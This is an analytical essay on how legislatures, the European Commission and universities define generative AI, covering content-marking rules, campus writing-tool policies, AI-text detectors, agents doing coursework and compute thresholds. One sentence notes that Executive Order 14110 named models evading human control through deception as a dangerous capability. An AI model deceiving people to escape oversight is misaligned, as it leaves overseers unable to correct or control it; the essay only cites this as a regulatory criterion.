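Article 50(2) covers "synthetic" audio, image, video or text content and does not mention training data. The European Commission explains content generation as "the generation of synthetic material by the AI system", which is close to circular. Its examples are more helpful, and show that content is synthetic if an AI system made it or altered existing material beyond standard editing. A mixture of human and machine work also counts. "Synthetic" here describes where content came from, so content need not be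 new to qualify.

Some state bills instead describe the output as "new" or "novel" content. People usually explain generative AI this way in conversation too. This wording is the hardest of the three to apply.

Legislators often borrow such phrases from one another, as California did from the executive order. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study by Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), covers 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced in state legislatures and Congress between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers used software to compare the bills' text with two model bills, which are drafts for legislators to adopt. Each year a handful of bills resembled the draft from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one in Congress, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, was very similar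 to it. Bills resembling the other draft, the Workday Model Bill, became much rarer in 2025.

A handful a year is few out of 1,804. The comparison also covers only those two drafts, so it doesn't measure how far "derived synthetic content" has spread. It does offer a way to catch copies that differ slightly from their source. Pham and colleagues warn that legislators copy language with "small but sometimes significant tweaks", and replacing "input" with "training" is one such tweak.

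The same researchers mapped the definitions in a bill as a network, linking each term to the terms its definition uses, and searched for loops. They found one among three definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act. They think some loops need only a small clarification, while others may open a loophole. A drafter can easily create a loop with the word "synthetic" by defining generative AI as AI that makes synthetic content, and synthetic content as whatever generative AI makes.

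### New compared with what?

"Novel" has no meaning until someone says what the output must differ from. If that is the training data, a chatbot produces something new when it misquotes a memorised poem but not when it recites the poem correctly. Only the developer can run the comparison, and someone would have to decide how similar an output can be to the training data and still count as new. The test doesn't work for software that nobody trained on data.

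It is easier to compare the output with the user's own input, because the user has both. But "new" could mean different in form or different in meaning. If a change of form is enough, a program that converts a paragraph to capital letters generates new content. If the meaning must change, a program that summarizes text generates new content only when the summary is inaccurate.

The last possibility is to count content as new only if it differs from everything that already exists. Patent offices apply something like this standard to inventions, using examiners and searches, but nobody could apply it to sentences. It is also far too easy to meet. A mail merge fills the blanks of a template letter from a spreadsheet. With four blanks and 100 possible entries for each, it can produce 100 million (100⁴) different letters, most of which nobody has written before. A perfect copy of an existing signature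 would fail the test, although forgery is one of the harms that output-based definitions are meant to address.

The most workable of these readings compares the output with the user's input, and the EU uses a version of it to decide which edits are exempt. For a rule about deception, however, "synthetic" is a better term than "new," because a fake recording misleads people about its origin whether or not its words are original.

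### Translation, noise removal, mail merge and search summaries

Machine translation changes nearly every word of the user's text but is meant to preserve the meaning, so its output is new only in form. The California wording, read literally, covers it because a translation into French emulates the French in the training data.

Noise removal in photographs is hard to classify. A camera records y = x + n, where x is the scene and n is random error from the sensor. A learned noise remover estimates x from y, using patterns learned from other photographs. Many image generators, known as diffusion models, repeat much the same operation, but they start from pure noise and a written prompt guides each step. It would therefore be hard to separate the two with a definition based on technique. Comparing output with input separates them easily, because almost all of a cleaned photograph comes from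 the camera and none of a generated image does. A photograph taken in near darkness falls in between, because the software must estimate details that the sensor barely recorded.

A mail merge produces new text, yet hardly anyone wants to regulate it as AI. A definition based only on whether the output is new would include it. Both California and the EU exclude it because they also require the system to be AI, meaning that it infers how to generate its outputs, and a mail merge only follows instructions.

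According to the European Commission, the marking requirement in Article 50(2) does not cover systems that only select or rank existing material, or internal tools that extract and structure data without summarising it. A search engine's ranked list of links therefore needs no mark, but an AI-generated summary above the list does, even when every fact in the summary comes from the linked pages.

| Example | California's "derived synthetic content" | Article 50(2), as the Commission reads it | New compared with the user's input? | New compared with everything? |
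|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Probably covered | Exempt from marking | In form only | Usually |
| Photo noise removal | Arguable | Exempt unless the substance changes | In form only, unless the software guesses | Usually |
| Mail merge | Not covered | Not covered | Only as a combination | Usually |
| AI search summary | Probably covered | Needs a mark | In form, and in substance if wrong | Usually |

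The test in the last column gives the same result for a mail merge and a language model, so it cannot define generative AI.

### The editing exception

Article 50(2) does not require a mark when an AI system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or when it does not substantially alter the deployer's input or its meaning. (Another exception concerns criminal investigations.) The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution, such as small edits for readability, grammar, quality or format, without generating new content. So whether content is new here depends on how it compares with the material the user supplied. An edit is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent".

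The exception applies to each piece of content, not to the product as a whole. If a program both corrects and creates, its provider must mark everything except the minor corrections. The provider of a grammar checker, for example, can leave a repaired comma unmarked but must mark a paragraph that the checker has rewritten in a different style. The exception passes the repackaging test well because moving a text generator into a word processor does not exempt the text it generates.

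It is harder to say which edits are minor. In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) published draft guidelines for consultation that listed translation, converting a black-and-white picture to colour, blurring faces, and deleting or obscuring backgrounds among the changes requiring a mark. Two months later the final guidelines listed all of these as exempt. The new examples reversed the outcome for a translation service, although the exception still depended on the same word, "substantially". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) calls the final text "substantially more detailed" than the draft and notes that it is non-binding.

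The draft arguably followed the words of the Act more closely than the final position does. To qualify for the exception, a system must not substantially alter "the input data" or its semantics, which most naturally means leaving both largely intact. A translation replaces the input data almost entirely. The final position makes sense if meaning is what counts, and there is a fair argument for that, since a faithful translation doesn't mislead anyone about what the original says. Adding colour is harder to defend on this ground. Software that colours an old black-and-white photograph has to choose the colour of a dress, which the photograph didn't record, and a viewer may take that choice as evidence of the real colour.

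The final guidelines exempt deleting a background from marking, but they require a mark for removing people or objects from a picture when that changes its meaning. Removing the crowd behind a politician seems to fit both descriptions. The Commission asks for a case-by-case assessment of whether an alteration is substantial. A human editor could probably make that assessment, but a provider has to build software that makes it automatically for every user's edits.

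The exception also limits what a reader can infer from a missing mark. An unmarked article may be wholly human work, a machine translation, a text that software has lightly polished, or the output of a provider that ignores the law. Only the provider and the user can compare the article with the original input.

Some outputs fall outside Article 50(2) regardless of the exception. The Commission excludes short strings such as single words, labels and image captions, material that passes between machines without any person seeing it, and source code. Code would otherwise fit the Commission's own description of text as a sequence of characters that people can read and interpret. The Commission excludes it because the rule is meant to protect people from deception and preserve trust in information, whereas code is for computers to execute. That is sensible for a marking rule, but it means that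 this output-based definition excludes code because of its use, even though code is ordinarily considered an output of generative AI.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on June 10, 2026, covers how to mark and label content but leaves to the guidelines the question of which content falls within the rules. Its section for providers covers marking and detection, and its section for deployers covers visible labels. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have since judged the code adequate, so companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will review the code at least every two years.

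This division of labour lets the code change while the definition stays the same. That is useful because watermarks, which hide a signal in the content itself, will need replacing as people learn to remove them. Providers whose systems were already on the market in August had until December 2, 2026 to start marking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### How a list of outputs ages

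The OECD's 2019 definition of AI listed predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs. This covered most commercial AI at the time, but a chatbot's essay or a generated portrait doesn't clearly fit any of the three. In November 2023, the OECD added "content" to the list and put "such as" in front of it.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word, so a defender of the old wording could argue that the definition covers it. But most readers would not call a finished sonnet a prediction. The argument also depends on how the system works, which an output-based definition is supposed to make unnecessary to examine.

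The omission was avoidable, since the European Commission had already included "content" in its proposal of April 2021, well before generative AI became a mass product. The OECD's addition of "such as" may matter more than its addition of "content". It turned a closed list into a set of examples, so the next unlisted kind of output, perhaps the actions that AI agents take, will not automatically fall outside the definition. But an open list is less precise, so it gives little help in deciding whether something unusual counts as an output. The OECD's revision also could not change laws that had already copied the 2019 text, including a 2020 act of Congress.

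Article 50(2) has gone back to a closed list. The European Commission calls its four types of content exhaustive, but also says that their interpretation should follow technological developments. It has already had to stretch one type to cover virtual reality, which is not on the list. The Commission treats it as video because it consists of a sequence of images over time. A three-dimensional mesh, the digital model from which software draws such scenes, needs no mark. Treating virtual reality as video works for now, but officials who keep a list current by reinterpreting its words do much the same job as a legislature that amends it, with less notice to the people affected.

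### What definitions by content type miss

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence of how common output-based definitions are outside the United States and China. It defines an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that matters to AI governance but hosts no developer of the most advanced models. The twenty include the EU itself, France, Germany, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom.

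Five researchers searched official sources between June 8 and July 30, 2026, and found 101 relevant laws, guidance documents, strategies and bills. A passage counted as a definition only if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised sub-class such as generative AI. Definitions of AI in general and passing mentions of "foundation models" did not count. AI models helped extract much of the material, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

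The search produced 52 definitions in 17 jurisdictions. The researchers recorded whether each one brings systems into scope by a written description, a quantitative threshold, the context of use, official designation, or the kind of content produced. They also checked each definition for six features of general-purpose AI: large scale, ability to perform a variety of tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and potentially high impact.

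Eighteen of the 52 definitions, about 35%, have none of the six features, because they define generative AI purely by what it produces. All the definitions from Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan are of this kind. Just over two thirds of the 52 don't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, and instead indicate breadth by listing types of content. The most common feature, training on vast unlabelled data, appears in 22 definitions, so many drafters described technique even though they could have relied on outputs alone.

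The types of content a system generates are a poor measure of the range of things it can do. A program that only clones voices generates audio. A leading language model may do so too, but it can also write software, plan an experiment and give legal advice. A definition based only on audio output doesn't distinguish between the two. Similarly, a definition based only on text output doesn't distinguish a large model from a weak imitation of it.

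Whether this is a defect depends on the rule. It is an advantage in a rule about marking AI-generated content. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that Article 50 could cover narrow tools such as voice cloners because it is not limited to general-purpose AI, and a cloned voice can deceive a bank or a relative whatever else the software can do. But a voice cloner is irrelevant to a rule about help with biological weapons, and the fact that a model produces text is almost no indication of how dangerous it is. Schwab and colleagues do not claim that every rule needs all six features, but their count suggests that many drafters used "generative AI" when their subject was general-purpose AI.

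The researchers chose the study's jurisdictions deliberately, so the 35% is not an estimate for the world. They also built the six features partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why only the EU has all six. To test whether admitting definitions of generative AI had shaped their wider findings, they left out the twelve documents that had qualified only through such a definition and had none of the six features. This made the general pattern sharper, because those documents were disproportionately non-binding and concerned with the use of generative tools.

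Few of the definitions carry much legal weight so far. Of the twenty binding instruments in the sample, only five define general-purpose AI or something like it, and the other fifteen impose duties without defining it. The wording will matter more if legislators copy it from guidance into statutes, especially where it leaves unclear whether a rule covers models or systems. Half the definitions concern models, and only four concern systems in the AI Act's sense. Eight more use the word "system" but list properties of a model, and another eight refer only to "AI" or "technology". A company that builds a writing tool on someone else's model could read one of these definitions and still not know whether it or the model's developer had to comply.

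## Campus rules and AI built into writing tools

Many universities define generative AI much as legislatures do, as AI that makes something "new" or "novel". Students must apply this output-based definition to word processors that can correct, rephrase and draft from the same menu. Unlike companies, which can pay lawyers to tell them whether such a definition covers their product, students usually have to decide for themselves, often in the middle of an assignment. A wrong answer can lead to a misconduct charge.

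### Five university policies

The University of Memphis' *Artificial Intelligence Tools in Teaching and Learning Environments* (2024) defines generative AI as AI that "can create new content and ideas". Students may not use generative AI tools for exams or assignments without their instructor's explicit permission, and they must acknowledge "all notable uses". The policy does not mention editing.

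Adelphi University's *Course Guidelines for Generative AI (GenAI) Use* describe GenAI as techniques that learn patterns from existing data and "generate novel outputs based on input data". After listing common chatbots, the guidelines add that Quillbot, a paraphrasing tool, and Grammarly, which checks and rewrites prose, "also use GenAI technologies". Instructors choose one of four rules for their course, from a strict ban to unrestricted use.

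West Virginia University's *Artificial Intelligence FAQ* defines generative AI as any tool that "generates or substantively edits content". The definition does not require the content to be new, and the first example listed is Grammarly.

Notre Dame's *Policy Update* (2024) argues that tools like Grammarly use AI to suggest revisions, so their suggestions are AI-generated text. An instructor's ban on generative AI therefore covers these tools "unless explicitly stated otherwise".

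Yeshiva University's *Undergraduate Artificial Intelligence in Teaching and Learning Policy* (2026) "deliberately does not distinguish between assistive and generative AI tools", because developers increasingly build assistive tools on generative engines. Every assignment has a level, from UG 0 (no AI) to UG 4 (AI required). If the professor doesn't state a level, it is UG 0.

The five texts differ in age and standing. Memphis last revised its policy in July 2024. Its business college repeated the definition a year later in the University of Memphis' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), which requires students to acknowledge any use. Notre Dame's ruling was still on its honour code website in August 2026. The Adelphi and West Virginia pages are undated. Yeshiva's policy is the newest, from August 2026, but it has a placeholder instead of an effective date, so it may not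 be in force yet.

### One essay, three requests

Suppose an instructor at each university bans generative AI and says nothing more. A student is writing an essay in a word processor with a built-in AI assistant and asks it to correct the spelling, then rephrase a clumsy paragraph, then draft a conclusion.

| University | Correct the spelling | Rephrase a paragraph | Draft a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
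| University of Memphis | No clear answer | No clear answer | Breaks the ban |
| Adelphi University | Depends on the software | Almost certainly breaks the ban | Breaks the ban |
| West Virginia University | Probably fine | Breaks the ban if the edit is "substantive" | Breaks the ban |
| Notre Dame | Breaks the ban if AI suggests the correction | Breaks the ban | Breaks the ban |
| Yeshiva University | Fine as spellcheck, unclear as a request to the assistant | Breaks the ban | Breaks the ban |

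All five policies treat the conclusion the same way. The problem is with the first two requests, which are the more common kind of help.

The Memphis policy defines generative AI by what it *can* create and forbids using the tool at all. An assistant that can draft a conclusion is therefore covered even when it only fixes a typo, which creates no new content or ideas. A rephrased paragraph is harder to classify. It should be new only in form, and it is unclear from the policy whether that is enough to count as "new content and ideas". The policy's description of improper use doesn't help, since it refers to submitting "personally generated content" as one's own work, which is what students are supposed to do.

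At Adelphi, the phrase "novel outputs" alone would leave it just as uncertain whether the ban covers rephrasing, but the ban also names Quillbot, a paraphrasing tool, which largely resolves the question. The university's general policy, *Academic Integrity*, supports this reading by requiring students to credit any technology that "generates, paraphrases, or reworks text". The ban covers "any generative AI models", so whether it includes a spelling feature depends on whether the feature runs on one, which the student can't see.

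West Virginia's FAQ warns students about using Grammarly to "create or substantively edit" their work. This suggests that correcting spelling is allowed, although the same page lists Grammarly as generative AI without qualification. A student using Grammarly on a paragraph would need to know when an edit becomes substantive. The EU's editing exception has the same difficulty with "substantially", but the EU publishes examples, while West Virginia tells students to ask the instructor.

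Notre Dame's rule is clear about the paragraph, but it has no lower limit, since a corrected comma is also a suggestion. A spellchecker that works from a dictionary presumably falls outside the rule, because the ruling concerns "AI-powered" tools. That distinction depends on how the tool is built, which the student has no way to determine.

Yeshiva classes spellcheck, grammar underlining and autocomplete of a few words as "minimal uses", which don't count as AI use at any level. A professor may restrict one only where it is central to what the assignment measures, such as spelling in a language course. UG 1 lets AI correct a student's text but not rephrase it, and drafting requires UG 3. This is by far the best set of answers, but it can treat identical spelling corrections differently. Clicking on a red underline is allowed at UG 0, while typing "correct my spelling" into the assistant beside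 it looks like a UG 1 use, because UG 1 covers using AI to correct spelling.

Yeshiva's exemptions also apply only to features "built into, or integrated with" the word processor, so the same grammar check is not exempt when the student runs it on a separate website. The policy's summary for students uses only "built into", so it is unclear whether a Grammarly add-in for Word is exempt. Read literally, the condition also cancels the policy's exemption for AI summaries that appear unrequested in search results, because those never appear in a word processor.

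### When the software or the rule changes

West Virginia University notes that Grammarly "has changed over time" and now generates text from prompts. Grammarly's website already advertised "full-paragraph writing" and a "sentence rewriter" when Notre Dame made its ruling, according to *University classifies Grammarly as generative AI*, a report in the student newspaper The Observer.

A software update can change how a campus AI rule applies to a student who keeps using the same writing tool in the same way. If the company behind a grammar checker adds a drafting feature, the program "can create new content". Read literally, the Memphis policy would now ban it, even if the student never opens the feature. If the company instead replaces hand-written grammar rules with a language model, the screen looks the same, but under Notre Dame's policy the student is now accepting AI-generated text.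 Yeshiva exempts autocomplete that offers a few words, so an update that offers whole sentences ends the exemption, even though the student presses the same key as before.

Universities change their rules too. In January 2024, Notre Dame told students only that editing written work with AI was "not recommended", according to The Observer's *Generative AI related honor code violations rise* (2024). In May, the university handled ten cases involving Grammarly and resolved them all without disciplinary action. By August, its ban on generative AI included editing. The university told faculty about this on August 22, but The Observer found that it had sent no general message to students.

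Notre Dame's guidance is still uneven. Its *AI Recommendations for Instructors* confirm that Grammarly's suggestions violate a no-AI policy. But the sample wording for a total ban in its 2025 guide, *Writing AI Syllabus Policies*, names ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot and no editing tool. A student who read only a syllabus with this wording would not learn that the ban included Grammarly. Notre Dame also provides Gemini, one of the tools named in the ban, to students aged 18 and over.

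Professors there disagreed about the ruling. Damian Zurro, who teaches writing, told The Observer that Grammarly's older features help inexperienced writers reach the point where a teacher can discuss their ideas. Patrick Griffin, a historian, thought that students should "struggle a little bit" with their prose and that they learn nothing if a tool removes the struggle. Griffin's argument is serious, but it has little to do with AI. A grammar checker made entirely of hand-written rules removes the same struggle, and a definition of generative AI would not cover it.

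Some universities instead write rules about a tool's functions. Texas State University's *AI Use in Academic Work* treats Grammarly's corrections as usually acceptable and its generative rewrites as usually a violation. Penn State's *Language to Support Course/Assessment policies on Students' Use of Generative AI Tools* includes wording that lets students use AI to improve their grammar but not to create content. In Australia, the University of New England's *GenAI writing assistants* advises staff to focus on features because products vary widely, and tells students to turn off generative features unless they have permission to use them. Students can do this in Grammarly, but other products build AI into every feature, so students would have to stop using them.

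### How students and staff understand the rules

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports a survey at a liberal arts college in which 79.3% of students said they understood when and where they could use AI in class, and 19.0% found the policies unclear. Only 31.4% said they knew how to cite AI properly.

But students' confidence is weak evidence that they understand the rules. *It's OK Because* (Kim, Toyama and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 undergraduates at 12 US universities, all of whom used AI for writing at least sometimes. Fourteen of them provided course policies. Some students misremembered their course's policy or confused it with another course's. One thought it acceptable to paste in AI-generated text because the syllabus allowed AI for generating ideas. Students like these could sincerely say in a survey that they understood the rules.

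Finding the rules also takes work, because they are often spread across several documents. *Wording Matters* (Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 694 policy documents from 101 US universities. The median university had six, from four offices. AI models labelled passages in the documents, and a researcher checked 342 of the labels and confirmed 331, but nobody checked for passages the models had missed. All 101 universities had at least one document that referred students to their instructor's authority or approval.

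Asking the instructor has drawbacks that the policies rarely mention. Mehreen and colleagues interviewed 20 students and 20 teachers. One student chose not to ask for fear of learning that AI was forbidden while everyone else was using it. A teacher said that individual approval is impractical in a class of 200. Yeshiva promises that nobody will hold a good-faith question against a student, and tells students who get no reply to follow the strictest reasonable reading. The promise protects students who fear punishment for asking, but it doesn't help those who fear being told they can't use AI.

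Poudyal (2026), in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, tested the written rules themselves by applying 15 invented cases of student AI use to the public policies of 20 Australian universities. Of the 300 results, 40.0% were clearly prohibited, 32.3% were potential breaches, 9.0% were permitted with conditions and 18.7% had no supportable answer. None met the study's strict standard for "clearly permitted". Poudyal measured disagreement between universities with

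H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) / ln(5),

where pᵢ is the share of universities in each of the five categories. H is 0 when every university gives the same answer and 1 when they divide evenly among all five. An even split between two answers gives ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43.

The universities disagreed most about two cases, in which a student disclosed that AI had rewritten their language or drafted a paragraph. They were unanimous when the assignment explicitly prohibited AI. But that case stipulated that the student had used AI, so it leaves open whether using a word processor's rewrite button counts as using AI.

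A second person, working without AI help, coded 75 of the 300 combinations and agreed with Poudyal on 43, so the percentages are rough. The two coders disagreed in more than four cases out of ten even though they had a written codebook and time to study the documents, both of which students lack.

### Detectors and edited text

Instructors seldom see a student's edits, so some use detectors, programs that estimate whether AI produced a text. A detector cannot show which campus rule the student broke. Adelphi University warns that the score from Turnitin, a widely used detector, does not show whether text came from a ChatGPT prompt or from Grammarly reworking the student's own sentences. Notre Dame tells students that a few AI suggestions can make a detector report a 100% likelihood of AI-generated text, and that this "is not a false positive".

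Some evidence supports the warning about small edits. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five language models polish 300 human-written texts to different degrees and ran twelve detectors on the results, about 14,700 samples. The detectors flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts that GPT-4o had minimally polished, depending on the detector. One detector flagged 47.7% of texts with minor polishing and 52.0% of those with major polishing, so its results were almost no help in telling how much polishing the AI had done.

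Newer tools do better. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports results for texts from the same collection, including some for EditLens, a detector that can classify text as human, AI-edited or AI-generated. One version of EditLens flagged 7.8% of texts with extremely minor polishing and 65.1% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT, an older detector, flagged about 10% of texts in Saha and Feizi's test when AI had edited 1% of the words. In the newer results, it flagged 1.5% of the most lightly polished texts but missed nearly all the heavily polished ones, so stricter settings probably account for some of the change.

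In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues at Notre Dame asked a model to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. The detector Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–15. The instructions asked for more than grammar correction, so these figures don't show how often the detectors would flag a student who had used AI only to correct punctuation.

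Whether such flags are mistakes depends on the definition of AI writing. Karr and colleagues analyse the same rewritten abstracts under two definitions. Pangram flagged 80% of the recent ones, and those flags are errors if the abstracts count as human writing with AI help. If they count as AI text, the errors are the 20% that Pangram missed. Under Notre Dame's ruling, AI-edited text counts as AI writing in every course, including those where the instructor permits the editing and a flag is no evidence of misconduct.

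The ruling also assumes that the student really did use AI. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, studied 135,389 documents by non-native English writers before and after human professionals edited them. The editors could use AI only to catch mechanical errors. Of 13 publicly available detectors, one called 5.8 percentage points more of the documents AI-generated after editing, while another called 10.7 points fewer. Polish alone can therefore move a score in either direction. (One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents, and the detectors were not the commercial ones that universities usually buy.)

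On January 28, 2026, a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to expunge the record of Orion Newby, a student it had accused of using AI to write an essay. The judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason", Newsday reported. According to the lawsuit, Adelphi had relied partly on detection software. Newby had said that university tutors helped with the paper, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. Adelphi's *Guidance for faculty in reporting suspected GenAI misuse* (2025) had already told instructors to treat a detection score as a reason to investigate further, not as sufficient evidence.

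### Rules based on level of use

Graded scales like Yeshiva's are spreading. *Syllabus Statement Guidance* (D'Annibale, 2026) recommends one, the AI Assessment Scale, to instructors at Dickinson College. A scale in SUNY New Paltz's *AI Use Syllabus & General Policy Statements* ends with "Full AI", which lets students use AI throughout without identifying what it generated. *From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) describes a small private university's simpler scheme, in which instructors label AI as prohibited, permitted or required for each assignment.

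A level is a use-based rule, and it resolves the question that the Memphis definition could not. Rewriting a paragraph counts as rewriting whether the student uses a chatbot, an add-in or a button added in a software update. Instructors can also set the level according to what an assignment is meant to teach.

The usual objection is that nobody can verify levels of AI use. Mehreen and colleagues cite earlier researchers who call reliance on unenforceable rules an "enforcement illusion", and one of the teachers they interviewed described compliance as "just sort of a trust situation". A tool described in *MixDetect* (2026) helps a little by estimating how much AI has edited a text. Across nine Grammarly operations, the best version's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the number of words actually changed, where 1 would mean that both put the operations in the same order.

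But levels depend on the kind of help as well as the amount. Under UG 1, AI may correct a student's vocabulary but not rewrite a sentence, even though both can change the same number of words. Under UG 2, a student may brainstorm with AI, which may leave no AI-written words in the essay. Poudyal found a similar weakness in the Australian rules, which were clearer about AI text that stays in the finished work than about AI help in producing it.

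Yeshiva University relies mainly on evidence of how students worked. Students using AI must keep drafts and notes, instructors may question them about their work, and detector output alone cannot support a finding of misconduct. Any use above UG 0 also needs a written disclosure. Several teachers whom Mehreen and colleagues interviewed found short disclosures uninformative because they didn't explain what the AI had contributed.

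The objection is sound, but it applies equally to a total ban. An instructor who cannot tell polishing from rewriting often cannot tell polishing from no AI use either. Levels do add more boundaries to enforce, but students who want to comply can learn from them what they may do, which they cannot learn from the word "new".

### Browser agents in coursework

All these rules assume that a student is writing something. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) describes AI agents that log in to Canvas, a common platform for online courses, with the student's password. The agents read the materials, complete quizzes and discussions, and submit the work, and to the platform they look like an ordinary browser. The document calls this "unauthorized participation in coursework". According to the University of Missouri System's *The scope of the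 problem*, some agents can already do most of the work in a Canvas course with little or no help.

Definitions based on content fit quiz-taking agents badly. An agent that selects option C in a quiz has not created "new content and ideas", although Memphis could still rely on its general rule against unauthorized assistance. Even Yeshiva's 2026 definition of an AI tool lists chatbots, writing and coding assistants, and media generators, but not agents. Yeshiva's default ban probably still covers them, since an agent that answers quizzes can also write.

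Other universities have made rules about access instead. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* tells users not to open Canvas with an "unapproved agentic browser", partly because an agent might collect restricted information such as the class roster. It suggests that instructors who allow other AI may want to ban agents explicitly. Brock University's *Guidance to Instructors concerning Agentic AI and Summative Assessment* says that anyone who uses an agent to enter university systems breaches the IT acceptable-use policy, as well as any academic rule. Under a rule like this, the university doesn't have to establish who wrote an answer or whether it was new.

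An agent still has to be detected, and it may look like a person using Chrome. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents* recommends locked-down browsers for online exams, but says they limit only some agents. McMaster University's *Agentic AI* emphasises the learning that students lose when an agent does their practice exercises, and cites research that favours redesigning assessment. Brock likewise advises instructors to reconsider how much online quizzes and exams count towards a grade.

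Software updates also cause problems for rules about access. If a browser maker adds an agent to a browser that students already use, a student who opens Canvas after the update may be using an unapproved agentic browser without having asked the agent to do anything. Missouri's guideline does not specify whether the agent has to be switched on.

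## Definitions by training compute and how the compute is counted

A compute-based definition uses a number instead of a word that people have to interpret, like "new" when a student asks whether a rephrased paragraph is new, or "AI" when a lender asks whether a regression is AI.

Training compute is fairly easy to obtain. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission decided it could not feasibly list every task a model must perform to count as general-purpose, so it used training compute instead. It chose compute partly because a single total reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) takes about 10^23 FLOP, as does training a model ten times larger on a tenth of the data.

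Developers also know a model's training compute early, because they have to reserve chips before training starts. A law can therefore impose duties before there is a finished model to test. In the EU, a developer must estimate the total before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also covers a developer that has only "initiated the training" of a model, if it intends to use enough compute to meet the bill's threshold.

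Large training runs are expensive, so a high compute threshold spares small developers. California's lawmakers wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Supporters of SB 53, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, argued that the companies it covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

The Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second and that training uses half of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, take roughly 56 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $112 million. Reaching the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 would cost about $11 million, and reaching its lower one of 10^23 about $112,000. The argument from cost is therefore good for the American state laws and the EU's higher threshold, but weak for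 the EU's lower one, which many small companies could afford to pass.

### Thresholds in the EU and the United States

California, New York and Illinois now use the same compute threshold. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

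| Rule | Threshold | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Indicates a general-purpose AI model, with duties on documentation and copyright | Non-binding; the underlying duties have applied since August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Has applied since August 2, 2025 |
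| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | "Frontier model"; its developer must publish a report on each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Much the same, with yearly outside audits of large developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits start in 2028 |
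| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 20, 2025 |

Under the state laws, a frontier model must be a "foundation model", which is a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier model. The laws attach further duties to developers with high revenue.

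The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. When a developer notifies the European Commission, it can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission expects evidence such as benchmark scores and does not accept safety measures as a reason to exempt a model. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

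The EU can also change its numbers more easily than California can, which matters if the thresholds become less accurate over time. The Commission may adjust the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and it can rewrite its own guidelines. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature on redefining the law's scope.

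Executive Order 14110 used compute only as a stopgap. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly as one that performed well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples were helping with weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. The model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be applicable in a wide range of contexts and be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from unlabelled data). A model still met the definition if it had safeguards to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities.

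The order told the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models companies had to report. Until then, companies had to report any model above the compute thresholds. These interim thresholds did not closely match the definition, which started at tens of billions of parameters. A biological model with only 1 billion parameters could exceed 10^23 operations and require a report.

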